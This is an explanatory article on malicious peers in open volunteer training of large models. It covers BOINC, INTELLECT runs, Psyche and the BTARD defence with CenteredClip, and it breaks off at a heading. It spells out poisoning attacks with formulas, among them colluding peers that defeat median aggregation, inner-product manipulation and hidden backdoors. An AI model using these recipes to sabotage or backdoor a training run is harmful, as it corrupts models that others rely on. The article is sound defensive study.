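# Malicious peers in open volunteer training of large models over the internet

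## How strangers train one model together, and how one of them can spoil it

In open volunteer training, people who do not know each other connect their computers over the internet to train one large machine-learning model without a data center. Each participant in a training run is called a peer, whether it is a home PC with one graphics card or a server with eight. Anyone with the required hardware can join an open (or permissionless) run without approval, while an organiser decides who can join a vetted run.

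Open runs now produce large models. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports one that trained a language model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters. Volunteers contributed 330 machines to that run over 40 days, most with consumer graphics cards, and the company Pluralis added a few of its own.

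Nobody controls what a stranger's computer sends, so one peer that sends wrong results can undo the progress of all the others, whether its owner is hostile or its machine is broken. Researchers have proposed several defences, but each one slows training, limits who can join, or relies on trust.

### From independent jobs to one shared model

Volunteer computing is an old idea, and dishonest volunteers appeared early. Most of its scientific projects run on BOINC, a software platform that a Berkeley team began building in 2002. The platform has about 700,000 active devices, according to *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019). Folding@home, which simulates proteins, attracted a crowd of similar size for its COVID-19 research in April 2020, according to *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues, 2021).

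Anderson describes the computers in such projects as "anonymous and untrusted". Some return wrong results because their hardware is faulty. Some owners fake results to collect the credit points that projects award. BOINC's standard remedy is replication. The server gives the same job to two unrelated computers, accepts the result if they agree, and sends the job to a third if they do not. Einstein@Home, a search for pulsars, assumed that everything except its own servers was unreliable, "even maliciously so", according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013). The project required three matching results in its first year and two after that.

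Running every job twice wastes half the computing power. To reduce this waste, BOINC's server can count how many of a computer's jobs in a row have passed the comparison. Once the streak is long enough, the server repeats that computer's jobs only occasionally.

All of this works because the jobs are independent. A wrong result for one stretch of telescope data doesn't affect the next stretch, and the server can wait for results (Einstein@Home typically gave its volunteers two weeks). But when peers train a single model, every step starts from the result of the step before, and all peers need that result at once. Diskin and colleagues note that this kind of work needs far more communication and offers no natural way to restart a failed job. By the time a second computer had repeated a suspicious piece of work, later training steps would already have built on it.

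### What the peers compute and exchange

A model is a long list of numbers called weights. To train a language model, a computer runs a batch of text through it and measures how badly it predicted each next token. This measure is called the loss. The computer then calculates the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight were increased slightly. A gradient step moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. For example, if a weight is 0.50, its gradient is 1 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.49. A large training run repeats this process many thousands of times.

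The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism. Every peer holds a complete copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own portion of the data. The peers then average their gradients and all take the same step, so their copies stay identical. Because volunteers' machines differ greatly in speed, each peer in Diskin and colleagues' system adds up gradients at its own pace until the group has processed a batch of the agreed size.

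Computing the average over home connections is hard. One option is a parameter server, a central machine that collects every gradient and returns the average. Suppose 100 peers train a model with a billion weights, at two bytes per number. Each gradient is 2 gigabytes, so the server must receive 200 gigabytes per step. At 100 megabits per second, which *Training Transformers Together* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2022) describes as a good home connection, that takes almost four and a half hours. Links inside a computing cluster are about a thousand times faster.

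All-reduce is a family of procedures that spread this load by having the peers average their vectors without a central server. In the "butterfly" version, each of the 100 peers is assigned one hundredth of the vector. Every peer cuts its own vector into 100 slices and sends each slice to the peer assigned to it. Each peer then averages the 100 versions of its assigned slice and sends the result to everyone. A peer now uploads only about 4 gigabytes, however many others take part, and the exchange takes a little over five minutes.

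Five minutes per step is still too long, since a hundred thousand steps would mean about a year of waiting. Several recent runs therefore exchange pseudo-gradients. Instead of sending a gradient for every step, a peer trains alone for many steps and then sends the total change in its weights. In Covenant-72B, a peer took 30 steps between exchanges, about twenty minutes of work on eight data-center graphics cards. This saves bandwidth, but checking a submission by repeating it takes more computation because the checker must repeat all 30 steps.

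### Why plain averaging fails

Suppose nine of ten peers are honest and send gradients of about 1 for a single weight, while the tenth sends −100. The average is (9 × 1 − 100) / 10 = −9.1. With the same step size as before, the weight goes from 0.50 to 0.591 instead of 0.49, a move large enough to cancel about nine honest steps.

The attacker can also set the average to any value. If there are *n* peers and the honest ones send *g* on average, a single attacker can make the average *t* by sending *n*·*t* − (*n* − 1)·*g*. In the example, sending −9 halts training and sending −19 reverses it exactly. Recruiting more honest peers does not help, because the attacker can send a larger number. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) states that, in general, one malicious worker in ordinary parallel training can shift the mean in any direction and so prevent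 the method from converging.

To do much good, a size limit has to apply to each peer's contribution before the contributions are averaged. Many training recipes already cap the size of the average to keep training stable, but that cap only shortens the model's step. If the average points the wrong way, the model still moves the wrong way.

### When the peers split the model

Data parallelism requires every peer to hold the whole model, but most home graphics cards cannot hold one with billions of weights. Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers into consecutive stages and places them on different peers. The first peer runs its layers on a piece of text and passes on the output, intermediate numbers called activations. The next peer feeds these into its own layers, and so on until the last stage computes the loss. The computation then runs backwards through the stages. Each peer receives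 a gradient for its output activations, uses it to compute the gradient for its own weights, and sends the gradient for its input activations to the previous stage.

Activation transfers are also large. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 32 layers. One block of activations is 67 megabytes and takes five seconds to send at 100 megabits per second, so a single forward pass with a transfer after every layer takes about three minutes. The same pass takes 180 milliseconds on data-center links. Pluralis made such training practical by compressing the activations about a hundredfold.

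In practice, systems combine the two forms. Pluralis-8B had seven stages, each copied across several peers. Peers with the same stage worked on different pieces of text and periodically averaged their weights.

In data parallelism, a false gradient is at least mixed with honest gradients before it reaches anyone's weights, while a false activation goes undiluted into the next peer's computation. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small error in an early stage can also grow as it passes through later layers, and may become noticeable only several stages later. An honest peer working on bad input then looks guilty.

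### Learning@home and Hivemind

The software behind many of these runs goes back to *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts* (Ryabinin and Gusev, 2020), which proposed a system called Learning@home. Ryabinin and Gusev expected 5 to 20 percent of volunteers' machines to fail at least once a day, so they designed the system to tolerate frequent failures. Their model consists of many small sub-networks, called "experts", spread across volunteers' computers. For each input, a selection function picks a few experts and combines their outputs. If an expert does not respond in time, the system leaves it out and reweights the rest.

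The peers find one another through a distributed hash table, a kind of address book that they store jointly. No peer holds all of it, and the number of entries each peer must know grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. In a small language-modelling test, Ryabinin and Gusev made experts fail to respond 10 percent of the time, with an average delay of one second, and training still converged. The failures seemed to help slightly, perhaps because they kept the model from memorising a small dataset.

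Learning@home's library, *Hivemind* (2020), turned the idea into reusable parts. Snewin, whose team built its own system on top of Hivemind, says the library supplied a hash table through which peers find each other, communication routines that keep working when a peer drops out, a mechanism for averaging, and a framework for spreading layers over many machines.

The averaging method is designed to tolerate network failures. Diskin and colleagues found that with several hundred volunteers, at least one has network trouble in most training steps, so an average that needs everyone would usually fail. They instead average in small groups and reshuffle the groups between rounds, so a peer that disappears affects only its current group. For example, 64 peers in groups of four reach the exact overall average in three rounds.

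That protects well against peers that go silent, but it does nothing about a peer that stays online and sends a wrong number. The peer's group of four averages the number in like any other. The mixing that makes the procedure efficient then spreads the error to sixteen peers in the second round and to all sixty-four in the third.

Ryabinin and Gusev acknowledged that a single expert returning invalid outputs could compromise the entire network's output and poison its neighbours through the backward pass. They thought that having many experts would give some resistance, and suggested ignoring outliers, but warned that careless filtering could also do harm. Six years later, *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) likewise says that their design copes with failing nodes but not with Byzantine ones, and adds that nobody has demonstrated it beyond 257 million parameters.

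Borzunov and colleagues faced the same question when they used Hivemind to train an image generator in public with 37 outside volunteers over two and a half months. Participants exchanged only arrays of numbers, never code, which protects the volunteers' computers from each other but doesn't protect the model. They advised anyone who sets up such a run to authenticate participants, use an aggregation method that resists outliers, or do both.

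### What a malicious peer can do

Researchers call a peer Byzantine if it may send anything. The word comes from a puzzle about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. In theory it covers broken machines as well as hostile ones, since bad data harms the calculation equally whether or not it was sent on purpose. A run has Byzantine tolerance if it still produces a good model when some of its peers are Byzantine.

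Gorbunov and colleagues sort the possible attacks on a data-parallel run into four groups:

- A peer can submit a false gradient. It might flip the sign, send a stale gradient from a thousand steps ago, or compute an honest-looking gradient on data with the wrong labels.
- A peer can cheat in its other role, as the one who averages a slice for everybody. This is the more powerful position, because the false slice reaches the other peers without any dilution.
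- Where peers can report each other, a peer can accuse an honest one.
- A peer can break the rules of the exchange, for instance by withholding data until the others give up waiting.

In a pipeline the list also includes false activations and false activation gradients.

Some attackers aren't trying to wreck the model. Snewin mentions a peer that sends random numbers because they take less computation to produce than a real gradient. The effect on the other peers is the same as sabotage. BOINC's experience with faked results suggests that this is a likely form of cheating if a run pays or ranks its contributors.

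Attackers are harder to detect when they collude. A single peer that sends −100 while the others send 1 is easy to spot, and Gorbunov and colleagues say their own crudest attacks would be easy to detect in practice because the vectors are so large. But if six honest peers each send 1, four attackers can stop training by each sending −1.5, which brings the sum to zero. Real gradients vary a good deal from batch to batch, so −1.5 might pass for an unlucky sample. Gorbunov and colleagues therefore assume that attackers coordinate perfectly and know everything except the honest peers' secret keys and the internals of the shared random draw. They also assume that fewer than half of the peers are malicious. Some such limit is hard to avoid for any method that judges a peer by comparison with the rest, because a coordinated majority would set the norm.

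The attacks so far are disruption attacks, meant to stop the model from learning or to make it worse in general. Their weakness for the attacker is that if they work, the loss goes up and everyone can see it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as an unusual phrase, so a model with a backdoor can have a normal loss. Most of the experiments on volunteer training, including those of Gorbunov and colleagues and of Dolatabadi and colleagues, measure resistance to disruption, so their results are not evidence about backdoors.

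Peers also come and go constantly, which is known as churn. Avraham and colleagues recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures during the 40-day Pluralis-8B run. In Covenant-72B, an average of 16.9 peers contributed to each round, but at least 70 different peers took part over the whole run. With churn, defenders lack long track records for peers, and an excluded attacker may be able to return under another name, or under many names at once (a Sybil attack).

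Honest newcomers can also do harm. A machine that joins Pluralis-8B downloads a copy of its stage, which is usually out of date by the time the download ends. If the machine joined the averaging straight away, its old weights would drag the average backwards. Avraham and colleagues therefore keep a newcomer's weights out of the average for its first 500 steps. It might be difficult to tell an honest newcomer from a saboteur by the numbers alone.

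### Public data and slow links

Federated learning is another established way to train a model on many people's devices, and much of the theory of robust averaging developed around it. It differs from open volunteer training in ways that matter for security. The data in federated learning are private, so a phone, for example, trains on its owner's messages and sends only an update to a central server. The system may encrypt the updates so that the server can read only their average. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) says that federated learning generally assumes good actors.

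Private data make verification very hard, because nobody else has the messages needed to repeat a phone's computation. A strange update may also be honest if the phone's owner writes in an unusual way. Gorbunov and colleagues cite a proof by He and colleagues that when peers' data differ in this way and some peers are malicious, no method can guarantee an arbitrarily accurate solution.

Volunteer runs for large models mostly use public text or images, which is the defender's main advantage. All peers can draw from the same pool, so honest peers' gradients should differ only by random variation. Shared data also lets peers check each other's calculations. In BTARD, a protocol by Gorbunov and colleagues, a public random seed determines which examples a peer must use at each step, so any other peer can fetch the same examples, redo the calculation and compare the results.

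Many robust substitutes for the plain average, such as the median, assume a trusted server that holds all the peers' vectors. A volunteer run may have no server that everybody trusts, and using one would bring back the bottleneck that all-reduce was meant to remove. Other Byzantine-tolerant schemes need no server but send several times as much data over links that are already the slowest part of the system. Repeating all of the work to check it, as BOINC did at first, would take at least half of the volunteers' computing power. A defence for this setting therefore has to add little communication and repeat little work, which in practice means relying on something it does not check.

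The five main defences differ in whom or what they trust. In the first, an organiser admits only known peers and trusts their identities. The second has peers recompute a random sample of each other's work, and relies on enough of the checkers being honest. The third limits the effect of any one update, and relies on most peers being honest. The fourth scores each contribution by its effect on the model, and relies on whoever does the scoring. The fifth applies when the model is split into stages. It places verifier nodes between the stages, and relies on those machines being trustworthy.

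## Admit only known participants

The simplest defence is to keep strangers out. An organiser approves people or companies one by one and gives them credentials, and the software refuses connections from anyone else. The run then accepts whatever its members send.

There is a strong case for admitting only known participants. An organiser checks each peer's identity once, before it joins, whereas checking the work uses computing power for as long as training lasts. In BOINC, duplicated jobs took half of the total computing power. An attacker can't pose as fifty peers if the organiser knows who is behind each one, and an expelled peer can't easily return the next day. If the people admitted are honest, vetting also keeps out saboteurs, backdoor planters and lazy peers without anyone having to recognise an attack in the data. A rule that filters updates by their size or direction may miss a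 backdoor that barely changes either.

A team that trusts its peers can also spend less time defending against attacks that might happen and more on slow links and dropouts, which are certain to happen in a long training run over the internet.

### From sahajBERT to INTELLECT-1

Diskin and colleagues organised an early vetted run in 2021. Forty volunteers used 91 devices, many of them free cloud machines, to train sahajBERT, a language model for Bengali. Volunteers logged in with their accounts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the software admitted only accounts on the organisers' list. At about 18 million parameters, the model was tiny by today's standards, but the run showed that a vetted group can include ordinary members of the public if somebody takes the time to approve them.

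INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, was more than 500 times larger. The company Prime Intellect and its partners trained it on one trillion tokens in 42 days (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). Each peer was a server with eight Nvidia H100s, a type of data-center graphics card. The run started with four peers and grew to as many as 14, or 112 cards, spread over three continents. Thirty companies and individuals supplied the servers at one time or another.

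Prime Intellect gives no formal admission rule. All peers were on one virtual private network, which outsiders could not simply join, but Prime Intellect says it used the network because the communication software needed one and because it encrypted the traffic. The acknowledgements list Hugging Face and the research firm SemiAnalysis alongside contributors identified only by handles such as "washout_segment_0b". Prime Intellect may have known more about these people than it published. But an organiser that knows only a contributor's handle and server has little leverage if that contributor cheats.

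Most of the engineering dealt with the slow links between peers, which carried only 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second. Each peer trained alone for 100 steps, which took about 38 minutes, and then averaged its pseudo-gradient with the others', following a method called DiLoCo. The peers also rounded each number they sent to 8 bits to cut traffic further. A background program kept measuring the links and arranged the peers in a ring that avoided the slowest links. Each exchange took a median of 103 seconds when all peers were in the United States and 469 seconds when they spanned three continents. Even then, the peers spent 83 percent of their time computing.

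### What PRIME does when a peer disappears

Prime Intellect's training framework, PRIME, lets peers join and leave during a run. A newcomer first downloads the current weights directly from a peer that is already training. The team tried letting the other peers continue during the download, while the newcomer skipped the current round and contributed a pseudo-gradient of zero at its end. This worked, but the newcomers' loss jumped slightly in their first steps. Because new peers arrived only every few days and a download took 30 to 60 minutes, the team chose to pause the other peers until the newcomer was ready.

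To detect departures, PRIME has every peer send a short signal, called a heartbeat, every two seconds. If six seconds pass without one, PRIME removes the peer from the group. A peer that leaves on purpose, or has enough warning of a crash, sends a "deathrattle" so that it is removed immediately. If a peer fails during an exchange, the others retry without it.

These rules don't fully handle even honest failures. The processes on one server belong to different communication groups, and if a failure reaches only some of the groups, the processes can end up with different records of who is still present. Jaghouar and colleagues call consistent timing across the system an open challenge. When 4 of 12 peers once dropped out at the same time, the team went back to a saved copy of the model.

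These mechanisms only detect peers that stop responding. A peer that sends its heartbeat every two seconds and a false pseudo-gradient every 38 minutes counts as healthy, and its numbers enter the average with the rest. The other peers would also struggle to identify it. In a ring all-reduce, each peer receives a running total, adds its own numbers and passes the result on, so it rarely sees another peer's contribution on its own. A dishonest peer could also alter the running total or give a newcomer altered weights.

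Before rounding, PRIME cuts off any number more than six standard deviations from the mean. This step exists to compress data, and it does not stop a peer from sending extreme values, because each peer calculates the mean and standard deviation from the numbers it is about to send. If a peer multiplies its whole pseudo-gradient by a thousand, the permitted range also becomes a thousand times wider, so the cutoff does not limit the increase. The report describes no check on whether a peer's numbers are right.

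INTELLECT-1's loss fell steadily while peers joined and left, which is good evidence that PRIME copes with churn. Nobody staged an attack, so the run doesn't show how PRIME handles malicious peers. Restoring a saved copy of the model would also undo crude sabotage, but the organisers would have to notice the damage and identify which peers to remove before resuming training.

### Psyche: approval first, openness later

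The AI company Nous Research released its training network Psyche in May 2025. According to its announcement, *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*, Nous would screen those who offered computing power to the test network and keep them on a whitelist. The network would become permissionless, or open to anyone, "over time".

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes the design. A coordinator program runs on Solana, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together). The coordinator keeps the list of participants, supplies the random seed that determines which data each peer trains on, and picks some peers as witnesses. If enough peers report that another has stopped responding, the coordinator removes it and the remaining peers train on its share of the data. This check serves the same purpose as PRIME's heartbeat.

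Witnesses confirm that the other peers have shared their results. The witnesses keep their reports short by using Bloom filters, strings of bits that can be used to check whether an item is in a set, with occasional false positives. A Bloom filter can show that a result arrived, but not that it came from honest training.

Nous planned to have peers repeat some of each other's work and compare the answers. Even honest peers' answers won't match exactly, because identical graphics cards can give slightly different results for the same calculation, and adding the same numbers in a different order changes the last digits. Psyche's compression method, DisTrO (a descendant of DeMo), adds more variation because what a peer sends depends partly on its own slightly different copy of the model.

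The plan was therefore to measure how much honest peers differ and accept anything within that range. Nous proposed three measures, each of which covers a weakness in the others:

- The Jaccard index measures how many entries two results share, but an attacker can keep the same entries and shuffle them.
- The Manhattan distance adds up the differences in value. Nous warned that an attacker might arrange changes so that the score stays the same.
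- The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two results differ. On its own it might miss shuffled results in which few positions change.

Nous said it had a theoretical model of verification, but "a practical implementation is still an open problem". If the accepted range is too narrow, honest peers fail the test, and if it is too wide, attackers can steer the model with small, consistent changes. Nous thought experiments were needed to find out how far they could steer it. *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*, by LambdaClass, which helped build Psyche, likewise describes recomputation as something selected peers "should" do and says the measures of similarity are still being explored.

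SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Nous also hoped the blockchain's audit trail would help it detect poisoned data. Once somebody suspects a problem, a ledger can help establish who took part and when. But it can't be used to check whether a gradient is correct, and Psyche sends gradients directly between peers, outside the blockchain.

Psyche's first run was Consilience, a model with 40 billion parameters that Nous Research planned to train on 20 trillion tokens. Nous later shifted its focus from that run to several smaller projects. Its *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls Consilience the largest distributed pre-training run ever in both parameters and data, but gives no figure for the tokens it reached. Covenant-72B has since passed Consilience in parameters. Nous said it moved on because the run had proved the method and it now wanted better models, and did not cite security as a reason.

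The next major test was Hermes 4.3, a model with 36 billion parameters. Nous further trained an existing base model on 24 Psyche peers spread across data centers. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that this version scored higher on a set of tests than a twin trained in the usual centralized way. That is encouraging for training over slow links, but 24 peers in data centers are very different from a large group of strangers. Neither announcement mentions open membership or a working recomputation system. Both date from 2025, so they can't show whether Psyche opened its membership or solved the verification problem during 2026.

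### INTELLECT-2: strangers generate, trusted machines train

Prime Intellect let anyone help train its next model, but only with one part of the reinforcement learning (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems many times, a program scores the attempts, and a training step makes the successful ones more likely. Anyone could run a peer that generated the attempts, called reasoning samples, while Prime Intellect's own trusted cluster calculated the gradients and updated the weights.

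Generating samples, the open half of the work, took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, and consumer graphics cards could do it. The team started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and gave it mathematics and programming problems. Each round used 4,096 samples, with 16 answers to each of 256 problems.

The split helps because checking a sample takes much less computation than producing it. A model writes an answer one token at a time, but a checker who already has the full text can run it through the model in a single pass. In Prime Intellect's TOPLOC scheme, the peer records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A trusted validator recomputes those values and compares them, up to 100 times faster than the peer generated the text. The comparison tolerates small differences between graphics cards but reveals whether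 the peer used an altered model or one that takes less computation to run. Making the fingerprints slows a peer by only about 1 percent.

Other checks target particular ways to cheat. A peer could save work by cutting answers short, so each answer must either reach the maximum length or end where the model gave stopping a probability above 10 percent. A peer could also write the text with a small model and use the large one only to make the fingerprints. Validators look for this by checking the probability the large model gives each chosen token. To prevent peers from picking easy problems, a formula assigns problems based on the peer's address, the step number and the peer's count of submissions. Validators examine a random subset of the submissions, usually within a minute. If a submission fails, the system discards it, then penalises and evicts the peer.

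The checks, as the report describes them, leave at least one gap. Peers also run the tests on the code that the model writes and report the resulting rewards, and the check on those rewards is whether they fall within set bounds. A peer could generate its samples honestly, report failures as successes, and still pass this check, because a false reward of 1 is within bounds.

Other parts of the system still rely heavily on trust. Peers download new weights from Prime Intellect's relay servers and use a checksum to verify that the file is intact. The team considered letting peers pass the weights to each other, but decided against it because it would add complexity and expose peers' internet addresses to one another, which could enable attacks. A central server also invites peers and hands out tasks. Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that this creates single points of failure and requires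 trust that may not suit a more open network.

INTELLECT-2 is a good compromise for reinforcement learning, where most of the work produces text that a validator can check quickly. The compromise doesn't carry over to pretraining, where peers mainly produce gradients, because the direct way to check a gradient is to recompute it.

### INTELLECT-3 returns to one cluster

Prime Intellect didn't use outside peers for its next model. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes two months of further training of GLM-4.5-Air, an existing base model with 106 billion parameters, all on a single cluster of 512 H200 graphics cards. The paper explains that the cluster had very fast links so that gradients could be averaged without waiting for the slowest connection, but it gives no reason for leaving volunteers out.

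Prime Intellect may have made this choice for speed or because it had a cluster available, and the choice doesn't show that the company judged outside machines to be a security risk. During reinforcement learning, 44 servers generated samples and 16 trained the model, so almost three quarters of the machines did the kind of work that strangers had done for INTELLECT-2. The design doesn't rule out outside help, since Senghaas and colleagues report that their software can generate samples on several clusters at once.

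### When a trusted peer turns

Vetting checks people once and then trusts their machines for weeks. In that time, someone can break into an approved server, or an approved contributor can turn hostile or sell their access. An encrypted private network doesn't help, because the intruder holds valid credentials. In a run like INTELLECT-1, with plain averaging and no limit on any one peer, a single compromised server would be enough to ruin the model.

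Vetting still makes the attacker's job much harder. They have to compromise one of a few dozen known parties instead of just signing up, and they can't turn one stolen peer into a majority. When the organisers find the compromised peer, they can revoke its access and ask its owner what happened. These advantages hold for sabotage that shows up in the loss, but they are weaker against a backdoor, which gives the organisers no reason to start looking. Vetting works better with a second defence, even one that takes little compute, such as a cap on the size of each peer's update.

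The other objection is that vetting participants gives up the openness that made volunteer training attractive. In the INTELLECT-1 report, Jaghouar and colleagues hope that pooled computing power could one day exceed that of any central facility, and cite Bitcoin, which grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years. Nobody had to approve Bitcoin's participants. Whoever controls a list of approved participants decides who may contribute, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of ending a few companies' control over AI development.

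How practical it is to approve every participant depends on the hardware a run needs. If it needs servers with eight data-center cards, there are probably few enough candidates for an organiser to approve each one individually. INTELLECT-1 had only thirty contributors. A run on home computers needs far more people to supply the same computing power, so the organiser has more vetting to do and learns less about each person.

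## Recompute a random sample of the work and ban the cheats

Gorbunov and colleagues presented BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce) at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2022. It checks the peers' work throughout the run instead of vetting the people, so nobody has to trust any particular peer. At every step, a few randomly chosen peers repeat the calculations of a few others. If the numbers don't match, all the honest peers stop dealing with the cheat.

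Most of the work goes unchecked, so a cheat will usually make several attacks before being caught. BTARD therefore also replaces the plain average with a clipped one, so that each attack moves the model only a little. Clipping alone would not be enough, because attackers can repeat a small push thousands of times.

### Two attacks that beat the median

Before BTARD, the usual defence against false gradients was to replace the average with a median or a similar rule. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. If nine peers send values around 1 and a tenth sends −100, the median stays around 1. Two attacks from 2019 let colluding peers get past such rules.

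In the attack from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), malicious workers all send the same value, shifted from the average but still within the natural spread of honest gradients. When 24 of 50 workers are malicious, they need only two honest values even farther from the average in the same direction to control the median. If gradients follow a bell curve, the attackers can expect two such values while shifting each weight's gradient by 1.75 standard deviations. For example, if the honest values for a weight average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, the attackers send 1 − 1.75 × 2 = −2.5, and that becomes the median. They can estimate the average and the spread from their own batches, without seeing anyone else's. With 20 percent of the workers corrupt, the attack lowered an image classifier's accuracy by 50 percent.

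The other attack is inner product manipulation. In *Fall of Empires*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) pointed out that earlier proofs only guaranteed a combined gradient within some distance of the true one. For the loss to fall, the combined gradient also has to point in roughly the same direction, which means the inner product of the two (multiply matching entries and add up the results) must not be negative. Suppose three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which is close to the honest average but has the wrong sign. The attack gets easier late in training, when the true gradient is small compared with the noise.

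*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) gives one formula for both attacks. Every attacker sends *ḡ* + *ζ*·*a*, where *ḡ* is an estimate of the true gradient and *ζ* sets the strength of the attack. For "a little is enough", *a* is minus the standard deviation of each gradient entry. For inner product manipulation, *a* is −*ḡ*, so at *ζ* = 1.1 the attackers send −0.1·*ḡ*.

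A better median would not solve the problem. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved that any method that ignores who sent what in earlier rounds can be left with an error that no amount of further training removes. In a single round, the attackers' shift looks like noise. Over many rounds, the honest workers' noise cancels out while the shift adds up, but only a method that tracks individual workers can detect this.

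Karimireddy and colleagues propose momentum as a remedy. Each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients, which makes honest workers look more alike and a persistent shift easier to see. BTARD tracks peers more crudely, by keeping a list of those it has caught cheating.

### CenteredClip

To combine gradients, BTARD uses CenteredClip, a rule from the same paper by Karimireddy and colleagues. It starts from a guess *v*, such as the previous round's result, and looks at the difference between each peer's vector *g*ᵢ and the guess. It shortens any difference longer than a limit *τ* to length *τ*. The average of the shortened differences is then added to the guess:

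*v*(new) = *v* + (1/*n*) · Σ (*g*ᵢ − *v*) · min(1, *τ* / ‖*g*ᵢ − *v*‖)

Here *n* is the number of peers and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. BTARD repeats this until *v* stops moving. At that point the shortened differences cancel out exactly:

Σ (*g*ᵢ − *v*) · min(1, *τ* / ‖*g*ᵢ − *v*‖) = 0

In the earlier example, nine peers send 1 for a weight and a tenth sends −100, which gives a plain average of −9.1. With *τ* = 1, CenteredClip settles at about 0.89. At that value, the nine honest peers each contribute about 0.11, and their total of 1 cancels the attacker's contribution of −1. Sending minus a million would not change the result, because the attacker's contribution is already at the limit.

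With seven attackers against nine honest peers, the result drops to 0.22 but still has the right sign. The method needs an honest majority because, with nine attackers against seven honest peers, the attackers' total pull is stronger and *v* keeps moving until it gets close to their values.

With a very large limit *τ*, CenteredClip gives the plain average, and as *τ* approaches zero, the result approaches the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors). Even when everyone is honest, medians treat rare examples as outliers, which is a problem for language models because text is full of rare cases. Karimireddy and colleagues trained models to recognise handwritten digits, using data in which each digit was half as common as the one before. With no attackers, models trained with three median-like rules learned only the two most common digits, but CenteredClip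 did not have this problem.

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that if at most 10 percent of workers are malicious, CenteredClip's squared error is at most a constant times *δρ*², where *δ* is the malicious share and *ρ*² measures how much honest vectors differ. No rule can improve on this bound except by lowering the constant. The constant in their proof, which they did not try to improve, is 4,000, so the bound gives little indication of how large the error is in practice.

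### One step of BTARD

At the start of each step, BTARD derives a seed for each peer from the peer's number and a random draw that all the peers made together in the previous step. The seed determines the peer's training examples, so a peer can't pick ones that suit an attack.

Each peer computes its gradient, cuts it into slices and broadcasts a hash of each slice. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible. Broadcasting the hashes therefore commits the peer to its gradient before other peers see it.

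The peers then exchange slices as in an ordinary butterfly all-reduce, and each recipient checks what it gets against the hash. The peer responsible for a slice runs CenteredClip on every version of it, broadcasts a hash of the result, and sends the result to everyone.

Next, the peers draw a random number together. Each peer picks a random string and broadcasts a hash of it. Once all the hashes are in, the peers reveal their strings and combine them with bitwise XOR. The result is random if at least one peer chose its string at random. Each peer hashes its string together with its own identifier, so that nobody can pass off a copied hash as their own, and a long random filler, so that nobody can find the string by guessing. If a peer refuses to reveal its string, the others ban it and draw again.

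The peers use the random number to test whether each slice was combined correctly. The number determines a random direction *z*. For each slice, every peer works out its own shortened difference from the result, takes the inner product with *z*, and broadcasts that single number. If the result is correct, the shortened differences cancel out, so the broadcast numbers add up to zero. The peers don't repeat CenteredClip for every slice because each of them would have to download everyone's full gradient.

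In the example with *τ* = 1, the nine honest peers report 0.11 each and the attacker reports −1. If the peer responsible for the slice had returned −5 instead of 0.89, each honest difference would be 6, shortened to 1, and the total would be 9 − 1 = 8.

A dishonest aggregator might have accomplices who report false numbers to bring the total back to zero. Other peers can check those numbers by recomputing the accomplices' gradients. BTARD also limits how far such a group can shift a result. Each peer reports whether the result for a slice is more than a set distance from its own version, and if more than half report that it is, all the peers repeat the calculation for that slice. This takes a lot of work, but Gorbunov and colleagues calculate that it would rarely happen in a run with a few hundred honest peers.

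Finally, the same random number determines the validators and the peers they will check. Each validator skips computing its own gradient for the next step and instead recomputes its target's last gradient. It then compares the result with the hashes and numbers the target broadcast.

### Why the hashes come before the draw

If attackers knew in advance when they would be checked, they could behave well on those steps and cheat on the others. BTARD prevents this by drawing the validators only after every peer has committed to its gradient, when an attacker can no longer replace a false gradient with an honest one.

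The zero-sum test depends on the same order. Suppose a slice has two entries and an aggregator knows *z* will be (1, 2). It could add an error of (2, −1) to the result, which contributes 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0 to each inner product. As long as the error doesn't change which differences get shortened, the total remains zero. If the aggregator must commit to its result before learning *z*, it has to guess *z*, and in theory a false result has zero chance of passing if the reports are honest.

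The last peer to reveal its string in the draw could otherwise look at all the others and pick a string that gave the outcome it wanted. Similarly, without the ban for refusing to reveal, a peer that saw an unwelcome result coming could break off and force a new draw.

These checks need not add much waiting on slow connections. One random draw serves both the zero-sum test and the choice of validators, and peers can run the checks in the background while they compute their next gradients. Gorbunov and colleagues' method needs only two points per step at which all peers must wait for one another, and one of those is in the background.

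### Accusations and mutual removal

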